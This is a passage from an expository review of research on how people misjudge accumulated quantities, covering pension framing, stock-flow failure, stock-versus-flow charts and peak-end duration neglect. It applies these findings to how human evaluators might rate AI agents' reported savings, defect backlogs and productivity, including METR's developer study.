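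The size of the pension had no detectable effect on these direct choices, so the reversal Goldstein and colleagues found may occur only when people rate one amount at a time. But the Irish lump sums ranged only from €200,000 to €560,000, whereas the largest amount in the American rating experiments was at least 20 times the smallest.

### Changes in saving and spending

The submitted draft of *The Illusion of Wealth and its Reversal*, which has one more study than the published article, describes a test with real savings. Nine financial advisers called 139 clients and told each of them either their projected balance at retirement or their projected monthly income in retirement. In the monthly group, 36% changed their saving rate, compared with 21% in the other group. The monthly group had already been saving more, and after adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that hearing the monthly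 figure raised the saving rate by 0.8 percentage points. The effect did not depend significantly on the size of the projected balance (p = 0.15), so the test found no reversal, though 139 people may be too few to detect one.

Smyrnis and colleagues report a field trial in which an Australian pension plan sent some members projections of both their final balance and their retirement income. In the first year, 12.7% of these members made voluntary contributions, compared with 11.5% of members who saw only their current balance. In a later online experiment with hypothetical choices, people saved more when they saw both projections than when they saw only one. This doesn't show that the two formats together correct the error in each, because people can save more without judging their position more accurately.

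*Personal Financial Information Presentation and Consumer Spending* (Levi, 2025) studied spending rather than saving. The experiment began in 2014 in a personal finance app and covered 3,138 users with a median net worth of about $600,000. The app showed randomly chosen groups their net worth as the inflation-protected monthly income it would buy for life, so $650,000 might appear as $2,000 a month. Some users also saw a chart comparing this income with their past spending.

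Users who saw the income under the name "Financial Sustainability Index", together with the chart, cut their discretionary spending by about 15%, or roughly $550 a month. The reduction lasted through the eight months of the experiment and then gradually disappeared. Total spending fell by about 6%, which was only marginally significant. Levi had not registered the analysis in advance, which was normal in economics at the time.

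The same index without the chart had no detectable effect. This is evidence against the idea that converting a lump sum into monthly income is enough to change behaviour. Going by the fitted lines in the second rating experiment, the median index of $1,561 a month should look much less adequate than $600,000. The chart may have mattered because it gave users something to compare the income with.

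Users do not seem to have compared their spending with the index very closely. Levi showed one group an index inflated by 20%, and they cut their spending by about as much as those who saw the accurate one. The cut was not necessarily wise, because the index shows what people could spend if they lived on their present wealth alone, and Levi notes that younger workers can sensibly spend far more.

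Another group saw the index under the neutral name "Life Annuity Index" and did not cut back. In some places Levi's paper describes this group as having the chart, and in others as not having it, so it is hard to tell whether the name made any difference.

*Consumer Responses to Income Versus Balance Information* (2026) proposes that people treat the number they are looking at as their budget. In its first study, 499 people imagined choosing between a $300 repair and a $1,200 full service for their car, then looked at a bank statement. One version listed four weekly deposits of $1,000 and two expenses, and the other listed the balance after each transaction, rising from $1,075 to $3,625. Among those who saw the deposits, 20% chose the full service, compared with 38% of those who saw the balances.

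The $1,200 service costs more than one deposit but less than the final balance. If people do use the number they see as a limit, the format should distort their judgments much less for an $800 service, which either amount would cover, or a $5,000 service, which neither would.

The paper also reports a spending game in which 425 people earned between $100 and $200 on each of 20 simulated days. They did best by spending nearly everything without finishing in debt. Players who saw only their daily income finished $279 further from this target than players who saw both income and balance. Those who saw only their balance did about as well as those who saw both. A balance already includes the effects of earlier decisions, which players who see only income have to remember. The bonus was at most 20 cents, so some players may not have tried hard.

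The paper predicts that incomes of $200 a day, $1,000 a week and $4,000 a month will affect spending differently, but it does not test this.

### One AI action, reported per week or in total

Nobody in these experiments rated an AI system, so applying their results to AI feedback is an inference. In action B, the purchasing agent saves $100 a month for 20 years. A report could truthfully describe this as about $23 a week or as $24,000 in total. An evaluator might compare the weekly figure to the price of lunch and the total to the price of a car. If evaluators respond as people did to small retirement funds, they will rate the action higher when they see the total.

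Suppose an agent at a large manufacturer saves $25,000 a week for 20 years, or $26 million in total. Almost no one earns $25,000 a week, but an evaluator may have little sense of how $26 million differs from $10 million, so the weekly figure could get the higher rating. The point at which the weekly figure starts to rate higher would probably depend on what sums the evaluator is used to, which differ between a corporate accountant and a freelance rater.

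A developer who had noticed only the first case might add half a point to the rating of every benefit reported per week. This would reduce the error for small savings but increase it for large ones. In the second experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, the income ratings would need to rise by 0.8 points at $100,000 and fall by 0.7 at $2 million to match the lump-sum ratings. Multiplying every rating by the same number would also fail, because the number would have to be above 1 for small amounts and below 1 for large ones.

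A correction that adjusted both the level and the slope could make the two sets of ratings agree. But the flip point more than doubled when the question changed from adequacy to saving, so the developer would probably have to re-estimate the correction for each type of task. Even if the ratings then agreed, both sets could be wrong.

Reporting everything as a total would remove the inconsistency but could add a different error. In the pension experiments, the lump sum was roughly what it would cost to buy the income. But the $24,000 total for action B is undiscounted, and at a discount rate of 3% a year the savings are worth only about $18,000 today. An evaluator who takes the total at face value would choose action B over an immediate saving of $20,000, even though the immediate saving is worth more at that rate.

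The case for a reversal is weaker when evaluators compare two outputs directly, as they usually do in RLHF, because the size of the pension did not affect direct choices in the Irish experiment. But direct comparison has other problems, because those choices depended on which option people started with and which one was on the left.

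## Reading totals from rates of change

An evaluator can turn a constant weekly saving into a total by multiplying. If the rate varies, or if one flow adds to a stock while another drains it, the evaluator must keep a running total, or at least work out whether the total is rising or falling. Since about 2000, researchers have tested this skill with questions about bathtubs, greenhouse gases and the customers in a shop. Many well-educated people do badly, though researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the questions themselves.

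### The department store

A stock changes only through what flows in and out. If S_t is the stock at the end of period t, I_t the inflow during that period and O_t the outflow, then

S_t = S_{t−1} + I_t − O_t

Net flow is inflow minus outflow. The stock grows whenever the net flow is above zero, even if the net flow is shrinking. A bath is therefore deepest when water starts draining as fast as it runs in, which may be long after the tap was running fastest.

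*All Models Are Wrong* (Sterman, 2002) introduced the department-store task, which became the standard test. A graph shows how many people enter and leave a store in each of 30 minutes, and finding when the store is fullest and emptiest requires no calculation. Arrivals exceed departures until the two lines cross at minute 13, so the store is fullest then. It empties from then on, so it must be emptiest at either the start or the end. The area between the lines after minute 13 is twice the area before it, so more people left than had come in, and the store is emptiest at minute 30.

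In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave this task to 173 graduate students at the start of a course at MIT. All of them had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The researchers accepted any answer within a minute of the right one.

| When did or were... | Right answer | Found it | Most common wrong minute |
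|---|---|---|---|
| the most people enter? | minute 4 | 96% | – |
| the most people leave? | minute 21 | 95% | – |
| the most people in the store? | minute 13 | 44% | minute 8 (29%) |
| the fewest people in the store? | minute 30 | 31% | minute 17 (30%) |

Nearly everyone could read the graph. Only six students thought the store was fullest in minute 4, when the most people came in. Most of those who picked a wrong minute had apparently compared the two lines without adding up the differences. Arrivals exceeded departures by the most in minute 8, and departures exceeded arrivals by the most in minute 17. Another 17% said the graph did not contain enough information to find the fullest minute, and 25% said the same about the emptiest.

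Cronin and colleagues then tried to make the task easier by using data that covered only 12 minutes, with no more than 15 people entering or leaving in any minute. The net flows were +1, +5, +1, +2, +1, +2, 0, −2, −9, −4, −5 and −4. Adding these up shows that the store has 12 more people than it started with after minutes 6 and 7, and 12 fewer at the end. The largest net gain comes in minute 2, when the store is still filling.

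The shorter series made little difference. Among students who saw it as a line graph, 52% found the fullest minute and 41% the emptiest, which was not significantly better than in the original task. Students did somewhat better with a bar chart (69% and 55%), but with only about 64 people in each group, the improvement could be due to chance. Neither a table nor a written list helped.

Familiar settings did not clearly help either. Among 47 undergraduates, 28% correctly identified when a stock was highest and 26% when it was lowest. Performance did not differ significantly whether the problem involved a store, a bathtub or the gap between two moving cars, but each group had 18 people or fewer, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

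To see whether people failed because they weren't trying, the researchers told 32 undergraduates that they could leave once they had answered everything correctly, but would otherwise have to stay for an hour. On their first attempt, 16% found the fullest minute and 13% found the emptiest. Students without this incentive did about as well, at 19% and 22%. An experimenter marked each wrong answer and sent the student back to try again. Of the 27 who had missed the fullest minute, four found it on their second attempt. By the sixth attempt, just over 80% of the group had found each answer, and the others never did. Some of the later correct answers may have come from elimination, because there were only 30 minutes to choose from.

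### Copying the shape of the flow

Cronin and colleagues call this difficulty in working out a stock from its flows "stock-flow failure". They attribute much of it to the correlation heuristic, a shortcut in which people assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. Someone who reasons this way expects the crowd to peak when net arrivals peak, and expects atmospheric carbon dioxide to fall as soon as emissions fall.

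The shortcut of assuming that a running total has the same shape as its net flow works when the flow grows exponentially. If the flow is e^(gt), the total is e^(gt)/g plus a constant, which has the same shape. Many economic quantities grow roughly exponentially, so the shortcut may often work well enough. For example, the US federal deficit and the national debt had a correlation of 0.80 between 1950 and 2005. But a smaller deficit still adds to the debt, which falls only when the government runs a surplus.

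In the most direct test of the heuristic, 282 MIT students sketched the number of people in the store beneath a graph of arrivals and departures. Each student saw one of eight patterns. When both flows were constant, 83% drew the right shape, but only 19% did when departures were constant and arrivals rose along an S-shaped curve. Across all eight patterns, 54% of the sketches were right, and 71% of the wrong ones copied the shape of the arrivals or the net flow.

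Some of these errors are more serious than others. In one pattern, arrivals fell steadily but stayed above departures until the end, so the crowd kept growing, but more and more slowly. About 44% of the students who saw this pattern drew it wrongly. Nearly half of those students drew a straight line going up, which has the right direction but the wrong shape. A third of the students who got it wrong, or about 15% of everyone who saw the pattern, drew the crowd shrinking in step with the arrivals. An evaluator who only has to say whether things are getting better or worse would still give the right answer after making the first mistake, but would give the wrong answer after making the second.

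In a much simpler exercise, the researchers told 37 undergraduates that a store started empty, and that ten people entered and five left every minute. The students had to write down how many people were inside in each of the first five minutes. Eighteen got it wrong, most of them by writing 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Misreading the question as asking about the change in each minute is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because none of the 18 could then find the minute with the most people inside on a simple five-minute graph, whereas about half of the others could.

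### How much the question matters

The students who said that the answer could not be determined may have done so because the graph does not show how many people were in the store at the start. This number does not affect when the store is fullest, but anyone who tries to keep a running count will look for it.

Fischer's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity* (2015), describes a study with Degen that tested this on 170 people. Stating the initial number raised success on the written version of the store task from 40% to 80%. In a graphical version, people saw how a stock changed and had to draw the flows that would produce it. Older versions of this task showed one flow as a line and the other as a single dot. Success rose from 16% to 40% when the researchers stated the initial number and drew both flows as lines. However, removing a feature of the graph that seemed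 to invite people to copy its shape had no effect on how often they did so. Fischer concludes that the tendency to copy the pattern is robust, even though the overall failure rate depends heavily on the format.

Fischer, Degen and Funke then tested whether people understood more than their drawings showed. Their 107 participants, aged 23 to 75, saw graphs of carbon dioxide being emitted and absorbed, and of children entering and leaving a playground. Almost all (97%) could read the graphs. When they could answer in words, 83% correctly described what would happen to the stock, and 89% could say how the flows would have to change to produce a given result. Only 57% could then draw the flows they had just been asked to describe. In the playground task, the number of children had to stay constant, so the two flows had to be equal. More than a fifth of participants drew two separate parallel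 lines instead of one line on top of the other. They may well have understood that the flows should match, but their drawings would have been counted as stock-flow failure in earlier studies.

Each participant also answered one of three questions that had no graph. The success rate was 98% for a question about a bathtub, 90% for one about a piggy bank and 70% for one about carbon dioxide. In the carbon dioxide question, emissions start at twice the rate of absorption and then fall by 30%. They are still 1.4 times the rate of absorption, so the concentration keeps rising. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reports a similar result, with about 80% of its 277 participants succeeding in a verbal format.

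These scores slightly overstate how many people knew the answers, because the verbal questions in the experiment with Funke had only three possible answers. If a fraction k of people know the answer and the rest guess at random, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/3, so a score of 70% implies that about 55% knew the answer. That is still high, given the claim that people do not understand the principle.

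Fischer and Gonzalez (2013), in *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, used the same store graph with two sets of questions. Their 148 online participants answered the original questions, whose answers are particular minutes, and a "global" set about longer periods. In the global set, they first judged whether more people were entering or leaving during minutes 1 to 14 and minutes 14 to 30, and then whether the number in the store was increasing, decreasing or stable in each period. For the two questions about the number of people in the store, success rates were 20% and 16% in the original format, and 57% and 77% in the global one. The researchers describe this as up to a fourfold improvement, and argue that people do better when they attend to the overall pattern instead of single points.

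Much of the improvement probably comes from asking an easier question. The global format divides the graph at about the right place, directs people to compare the two flows, and offers three answers. The same correction for guessing lowers 57% and 77% to about 36% and 66%. Finding the emptiest minute also requires comparing two areas, which the global questions do not.

The experiment included a better test of the explanation. Before the store task, some participants described the overall shape of several US states on a map, a task meant to make them look at whole patterns. Others described where the state capital was, or named something typical of the state. Among people who answered the original questions first, 24% of those who had described overall shapes got the fullest minute right, against 12% of the others. For the emptiest minute, the figures were 18% and 7%. Both differences fell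 just short of statistical significance.

The original data also partly support the critics. In the 12-minute version, among students who got the fullest minute wrong, 44% of those given a line graph chose the minute with the largest net inflow, compared with 3% of those given a table and 6% of those given a written list. Students failed about as often in all three formats, but they copied the shape of the flow mainly when a graph showed it. About half of the wrong answers in every format were that the fullest minute could not be determined.

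Most people can apply the principle of accumulation when a question states the inflow and outflow side by side in words, so Cronin and colleagues' conclusion that many people lack a basic understanding of it now looks too strong. People are much less reliable when they have to find the relevant comparison in a series of figures, as someone reading an agent's logs or a chart of its results usually must.

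Training seems to help, though the evidence that it carries over to new problems is less encouraging. Sterman argues that people can learn to reason about stocks and flows by working with formal models and simulations. Even after an exercise with constant flows that half the students got wrong, 27% found the minute when the stock was largest on the next graph, compared with 8% of similar students who had not done the exercise. *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?* found that people did better after being taught with pictures that showed each flow as the amount of stock added or removed per unit of time. Gonzalez and Wong (2011), in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, found fewer errors when people compared problems in which the stocks behaved alike, but the benefit depended on how similar the problems looked. Evaluators who practise on bathtub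 problems may therefore not recognise the same structure in a list of software defects.

### Opposite verdicts on the same record

People who understand a chart can still be swayed by whether it shows a stock or a flow. *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows* (Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio, 2020) demonstrated this in six online experiments with 2,109 participants. The first three used official data on US private-sector jobs from 2007 to 2013. During 2009, Barack Obama's first year as president, the economy kept losing jobs, but fewer each month. A chart of the total number of jobs therefore slopes down in that year, while a chart of the monthly change slopes up.

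Each participant saw one of the two charts. The table gives the share who answered that things had got better.

| Participants | Question | Saw total jobs | Saw monthly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Obama's effect on the economy, 2009 | 24% | 66% |
| 200 | Obama's effect on the economy, 2009 | 29% | 73% |
| 200 (same people) | Change in the economy, 2009 | 28% | 78% |
| 401, half asked about each year | Change in the economy, 2009 | 8% | 77% |
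| | Change in the economy, 2010 | 80% | 58% |

In the first two experiments, the choice of chart shifted the average rating of Obama's effect by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly one standard deviation. In the second experiment, this shift was larger than the 1.2-point gap between self-described liberals and conservatives. The direction of the effect depended on the period. In 2010, when the total was rising and the monthly gains were roughly flat, people who saw the total were instead the more positive group.

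Few of these people had misread the charts. In the first experiment, 82% of those who saw monthly changes said the number of jobs began to rise sometime between September 2009 and May 2010, as did 90% of those who saw the total. People answered this question about a stock far better than the questions about the department store. The jobs chart made it easier by plotting the net flow, so they only had to see where it crossed zero.

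Each person in these experiments saw only one chart, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the researchers assigned the charts at random, so the two groups would probably have given similar answers to the same chart. The 42-point difference in the first experiment therefore implies that at least roughly four people in ten would have answered differently about whether Obama had improved the economy if they had seen the other chart. It is harder to say which answer was wrong, because judging a president who takes office while jobs are disappearing depends partly on what one thinks would have happened otherwise, and the charts affected that too. In the second experiment, people looked at the record up to January 2009 and predicted the following year. The predictions of those who saw monthly changes implied average losses of 918,000 jobs a month, compared with 296,000 for those who saw the total.

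The other three experiments asked participants to forecast invented series, such as the money in a bank account. One of them, with 605 participants, also checked whether people could describe the data correctly, which helps to separate this effect from stock-flow failure. The table shows how many participants forecast that a rising stock would be higher a year later.

| Series | Participants | Saw the stock | Saw the flow |
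|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flow | everyone | 98% | 63% |
| | those who described it correctly | 97% | 90% |
| Shrinking flow | everyone | 96% | 15% |
| | those who described it correctly | 97% | 25% |

When the flow is constant, the difference mostly disappears among people who understood the data, so misreading explains most of it, but the difference remains large when the flow is shrinking. People seem to extend whichever line they see. Extending the stock line gives further growth, while extending the flow line leads towards zero and then to losses. Participants who saw both charts made forecasts that fell in between.

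The effect also appears when people see the figures in a table, as some of the 401 participants did in the last experiment. The stock was again rising while the flow shrank. Among participants who described the table correctly, 86% of those who saw the stock predicted an increase, compared with 42% of those who saw the flow.

The same three researchers found a similar pattern during the coronavirus pandemic. In *Stocks, Flows, and Risk Response to Pandemic Data*, Reinholtz, Maglio and Spiller (2021) showed people either the number of new cases each day or the total number of cases so far. When new cases were falling, people who saw the daily figures judged the current risk to be lower than people who saw the total. These judgements predicted whether people said they would do things such as eat inside a restaurant. For one experiment, registered as *Stock Flow Coronavirus JEP:A 2020-11-05*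 (Reinholtz, Spiller and Maglio, 2020), the researchers planned to recruit 600 participants, use a risk scale from 0 to 10 and ask about 13 activities. They expected the two displays to produce similar judgements when new cases were rising, because both lines would then slope upwards.

There is a stronger argument in this case that showing the total is misleading, because the chance of catching a disease this week depends on how many people are infectious now. Recent new cases are a better guide to that than a total, which includes everyone who has already recovered and can never go down. In Medical Xpress' *Showing different types of COVID-19 data can directly influence behavior* (2022), Maglio says that continuing to show only the total while daily cases stay low may be disingenuous, though he also thinks there is no neutral way to present such data. A developer can't solve the problem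 just by telling evaluators to look at totals, because some totals leave out an outflow that matters, such as recoveries.

### A growing backlog behind an improving chart

None of these experiments involved AI systems, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose a program has 20 unresolved defects when a coding agent starts working on it. The agent introduces ten new defects in the first week, then eight, six and four in the following weeks, while engineers fix three a week.

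| Week | New defects | Fixed | Net change | Backlog at end of week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | +7 | 27 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | +5 | 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | +3 | 35 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 36 |

The number of new defects per week falls by 60% over the month, while the backlog grows by 16.

An evaluator who sees only the chart of new defects might use the correlation heuristic and assume that the backlog is shrinking. The store in which arrivals fell but stayed above departures had the same pattern, and about 15% of the MIT students drew a shrinking crowd. Contract raters with less mathematical training might do worse. But the failure rates of 56% and 69% in the department-store task are probably too pessimistic a guide, because the evaluator doesn't have to find an exact minute. The carbon dioxide question is closer because its inflow also falls but stays above the outflow, and 70% of people got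 it right when they read it in words. An evaluator would need to know how many defects the engineers were fixing, which a chart of the agent's own output might leave out.

Another evaluator might realise that the backlog is growing and still rate the agent well because the line on the chart is heading in the right direction. A colleague who saw the backlog climb from 20 to 36 might rate the agent poorly. Testing their arithmetic would not reveal the problem, because both can understand the figures and still disagree, as most people who disagreed about 2009 could read the jobs charts.

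Either rating could be right, depending on what the developer wants to know. New defects are the better measure of whether the agent is working more carefully than it did a month ago, which it is, while the backlog is the better measure of whether the program is in better condition, which it isn't. An instruction to "rate the agent's progress" could mean either, so an evaluator's rating may depend on which chart they happen to see.

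The harm to users depends on the backlog. Suppose each unresolved defect also costs the company $50 a week in customer support. The defects above the original 20 then cost $350 in the first week, $600 in the second, $750 in the third and $800 in the fourth. If the agent introduces two defects in week five and none after that, the backlog returns to 20 only at the end of week ten. If the agent instead keeps introducing three a week, the chart of new defects will show a lasting improvement of 70%, while the company keeps paying an extra $800 every week.

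## Summing up an episode after it has ended

An evaluator who has watched an agent work all afternoon, or used it for a month, often has no chart to consult and has to give a single rating from memory. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the early 1990s. Most of their early experiments used unpleasant experiences, such as cold water and medical examinations, because people can report how bad each moment feels and later judge the whole experience.

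### The worst moment and the last one

Duration neglect is the tendency for an episode's length to have very little effect on people's overall judgement of it. According to the peak-end rule, they instead judge it by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its final one.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) compare these habits with the standard of adding up the moments. In a course of painful injections, each injection adds its own pain to the total. By this standard, an extra painful moment can never improve an episode, a principle they call temporal monotonicity.

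People break this principle even when they can see the figures. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which participants read a series of discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The table shows what different rules imply for these two series and for a third, longer one.

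| Rule | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | 35 |
| Average of all moments | 5 | 4.75 | 5 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and adding duration explained only another 3%.

In the main experiment, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. When they had to pick one trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a replication, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

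Only six students thought the longer trial had been shorter, and nine saw no difference, so about half knew it had lasted longer. But the students' choices correlated only weakly with their judgements of length (0.16) and strongly with their judgements of overall discomfort (0.80). Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people had the information and did not use it. If evaluators behave the same way, telling them how long an effect lasted may not be enough to make them take the duration into account.

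The researchers call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water, although they didn't test this. A milder memory is arguably worth a little extra pain, but this defense is much weaker when the episode is a stream of money, because a company's bank balance doesn't depend on how anyone remembers the year.

The cold-water experiment is better evidence that people don't add up discomfort over time than that they follow the peak-end rule. Adding thirty milder seconds to a trial also lowers its average discomfort, so a person who judged by the average would also choose the longer trial.

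Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in 154 patients undergoing colonoscopy, an internal examination of the bowel. The patients rated their pain every minute, then judged the whole procedure immediately afterwards and again a month later. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but length had no significant effect on either judgement, while the worst and final moments predicted both well. The doctors and nurses also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's ratings. Their judgements also followed the worst and final moments and were unrelated to length. Of the people in these early studies, the doctors and nurses are most like AI evaluators, because they were trained observers judging someone else's experience.

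In a later trial, *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), doctors briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end of the procedure for a random half of 682 patients. This made the examination longer but its last moments milder, and these patients remembered it as somewhat less unpleasant than the other patients did.

### Payments that people receive and payments they work for

Errors in remembering a series of payments are easier to measure than errors in remembering pain, because payments can be added up and pain has no agreed unit. In *The retrospective evaluation of payment sequences*, Langer, Sarin and Weber (2000; journal version 2005) asked whether people who had experienced different series of payments would choose the one with the highest total.

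When participants simply received the payments, they mostly chose the series with the highest total, and the researchers found no systematic effect of the peak, the ending or the length. Participants often failed to choose the series with the highest total when the payments depended on their effort and performance in strenuous tasks. They then showed strong duration neglect and a weaker but significant end effect. The number of large losses in a series also strongly affected how attractive it seemed.

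This experiment is the closest to the evaluator's task, and it suggests that the danger depends on whether the evaluator only reads about the results or also works with the agent. An evaluator who reads a list of monthly savings is in much the same position as the participants who only received money. One who has spent a month correcting an agent's mistakes has also experienced the work and frustration, and may remember the three worst failures better than the hundreds of small savings. However, no one in the experiment judged an AI system, and laboratory payments end far sooner than a year of savings.

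An invented example shows how duration neglect could affect a rating. One agent saves a company $100 a month for two years and then nothing. Another does the same but also saves $60 a month for a third year.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total saved | $2,400 | $3,120 |
| Average per month while savings last | $100 | $87 |
| Average of peak and end | $100 | $80 |

An evaluator who judges by either average will prefer the first agent, although the second saved $720 more. If the amounts are losses, the same evaluator will think the second agent did less damage, although it did more.

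### The appeal of improvement

People also care whether a series gets better or worse over time. Many prefer rising payments to constant ones, even when the rising payments have a lower present value. They could do better by taking the constant payments and saving some of the early money, unless they doubt they would save it.

Loewenstein and Prelec proposed a model of this preference in 1993. As *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* explains, it adds two terms to the total utility of a sequence, one for improvement and one for how the outcomes are spread:

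V = Σ u_t + β Σ d_t + σ Σ |d_t|

Here u_t is the utility of the outcome in period t, and d_t is how far the running total of utility falls below what it would be if the same overall total were spread evenly across the periods. A positive β means the person likes improvement, and a negative σ means they dislike unevenness.

Suppose an agent saves $50, $100 and $150 in three successive months. A level sequence would total $100 after the first month and $200 after the second, so the actual savings are $50 behind at both points and catch up in the third month. If utility equals dollars, β is 0.1 and σ is zero, the sequence is worth 300 + 0.1 × 100 = 310. The same savings in reverse order are worth 290, although they have a higher present value at any positive discount rate.

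An evaluator can reasonably favour the rising sequence because it suggests that the fourth month will be better still. That reason does not apply if the agent's work is finished and nothing more will follow. The preference is also hard to separate from the end effect, since a rising sequence always finishes at its highest point.

### Where the evidence is weak

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from studies of how people look back on experiences. The peak-end score had a correlation of 0.58 with the overall judgement, which corresponds to about a third of the variation. This effect was stronger than those of the experience's beginning, trend or variability, and duration had essentially no effect.

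But the average of all the moments predicted people's judgements about as well as the peak and end did. The peak and end are part of that average and usually move with it, so someone who judged by the plain average would still appear to follow the peak-end rule to some extent. The meta-analysis therefore supports duration neglect more firmly than it supports the idea that the peak and end outweigh the other moments. The result for duration should also be read with some caution, because some of the experiences may have varied little in length, as workdays do, and length can't explain much if it hardly varies.

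For a stream of effects, duration neglect is the more damaging error. The total effect is the average multiplied by the duration, so an evaluator who remembers the average perfectly but ignores the duration will give the same rating to $100 a month for two years and $100 a month for 20 years.

Mah and Bernstein (2019) tried to replicate an earlier study of the peak-end rule and found little evidence for it in children or adults. They conclude that the rule has little or no effect on judgements of small, simple, positive experiences. Many of the benefits that an AI assistant provides, such as a few minutes saved on an email, are of this kind. Kahneman and colleagues expected exceptions to the rule. They thought duration would matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expect, and suspected that the first moments sometimes dominate.

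Duration neglect also depends on the display. Liersch and McKenzie (2009) used series of ratings such as 2, 5, 8 and 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, which have the same average, peak and end, although the second lasts more than twice as long. People neglected duration when they read the ratings as numbers, but not when they saw them as graphs, probably because a graph gives each extra minute its own space on the page. In the department-store task, however, people copied the shape of the flow mainly when a graph showed it, so developers who use graphs to reduce duration neglect may encourage this other error.

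### Video clips and robot corrections

Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences have mostly avoided the problem by keeping episodes short. Christiano and colleagues used clips that lasted a second or two, so evaluators had little to remember. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* showed each pair of looping clips side by side to further reduce the influence of memory.

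The paper does not establish whether seeing clips more than once helped, because it has no comparison group that saw each clip only once. Preferences from 62 people produced good rewards for balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, but not for a maze or a driving task. In the maze, the learned reward favoured the whole upper third instead of the food located there. The researchers' explanation is that their method divides credit evenly among the steps of a run, and most runs that reached the upper third went on to find the food. The error may therefore not have come from the raters' memories.

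*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* builds a pattern inspired by the peak-end rule into the learning method itself. It uses 876 corrections that 120 people made while supervising a robot, and tries two guesses about how they valued its behaviour before they stepped in. One is that the value fell steadily. The other, which the paper calls the peak-and-drop hypothesis, is that the value V rose until some moment t_p and then fell until the correction at t_c:

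V(x_{t+1}) > V(x_t) for t < t_p

V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) for t_p ≤ t < t_c

Here x_t describes the robot's state at step t. Nobody can observe when the peak occurred, so the software alternates between choosing the most likely peak for each run and refitting the values.

Nobody can observe a person's values either, so the paper checks whether the learned values help to infer the person's goal and forecast corrections. Preferences taken from the period before a correction did well at forecasting, but this doesn't show that people overweight peaks or endings. When a robot moves towards a cup and then veers away, its performance really does improve and then worsen, and an unbiased observer would see the same pattern. The supervisors also stepped in while the robot was moving, so they were not looking back on a finished episode.

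The paper compares a whole corrected path with the robot's planned one by scoring each on the average value of its steps. A path's length therefore doesn't affect its score, which builds duration neglect into the model whether or not people's judgements show it.

Neither paper measured the bias itself. A direct test would show evaluators the same events in different orders, or with a mild stretch added at the end, and compare the ratings. It would also have to rule out good reasons for caring about the ending. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found that the final state of a segment affects people's preferences, but a robot that finishes next to its goal will probably reach it soon, so a sensible evaluator should give it credit.

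*PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to reduce labelling work. Its software predicts when a video-game player's emotions changed sharply, asks the player to label only those moments, and fills in the rest. In a test with 25 people, this reduced the workload without making the labels worse. However, the players were describing their own feelings. Filling in the gaps would be riskier for an agent's run, where a slow loss may have no sharp turning point.

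### How much time AI saved

The best-known evidence that people misjudge an accumulated effect of AI comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, were far weaker than today's.

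Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. After the study, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Both figures came from the developers. They reported how long they had spent on each task, about two hours on average, and gave the overall estimate only after the study ended. Reporting the time for each task required far less memory than the overall estimate, for which they had to compare about eight tasks done with AI to about eight different tasks done without it. Because nobody did the same task both ways, even a developer with a perfect memory could have made a large error. But errors of that kind should have made some estimates too high and others too low, and the average was almost 40 percentage points too favourable to AI.

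The peak-end rule could explain this if the developers remembered when AI produced a page of working code and forgot the time they spent waiting and checking. Expectations could explain it equally well. The final estimate was only four points below the forecast, and experts in economics and machine learning, who had done none of the work, predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The trial can't separate the two explanations. It also tested people's sense of how their own hours had added up, not their ratings of an AI's behaviour. A developer could judge every piece of AI-written code correctly and still misjudge the total time spent over a month.

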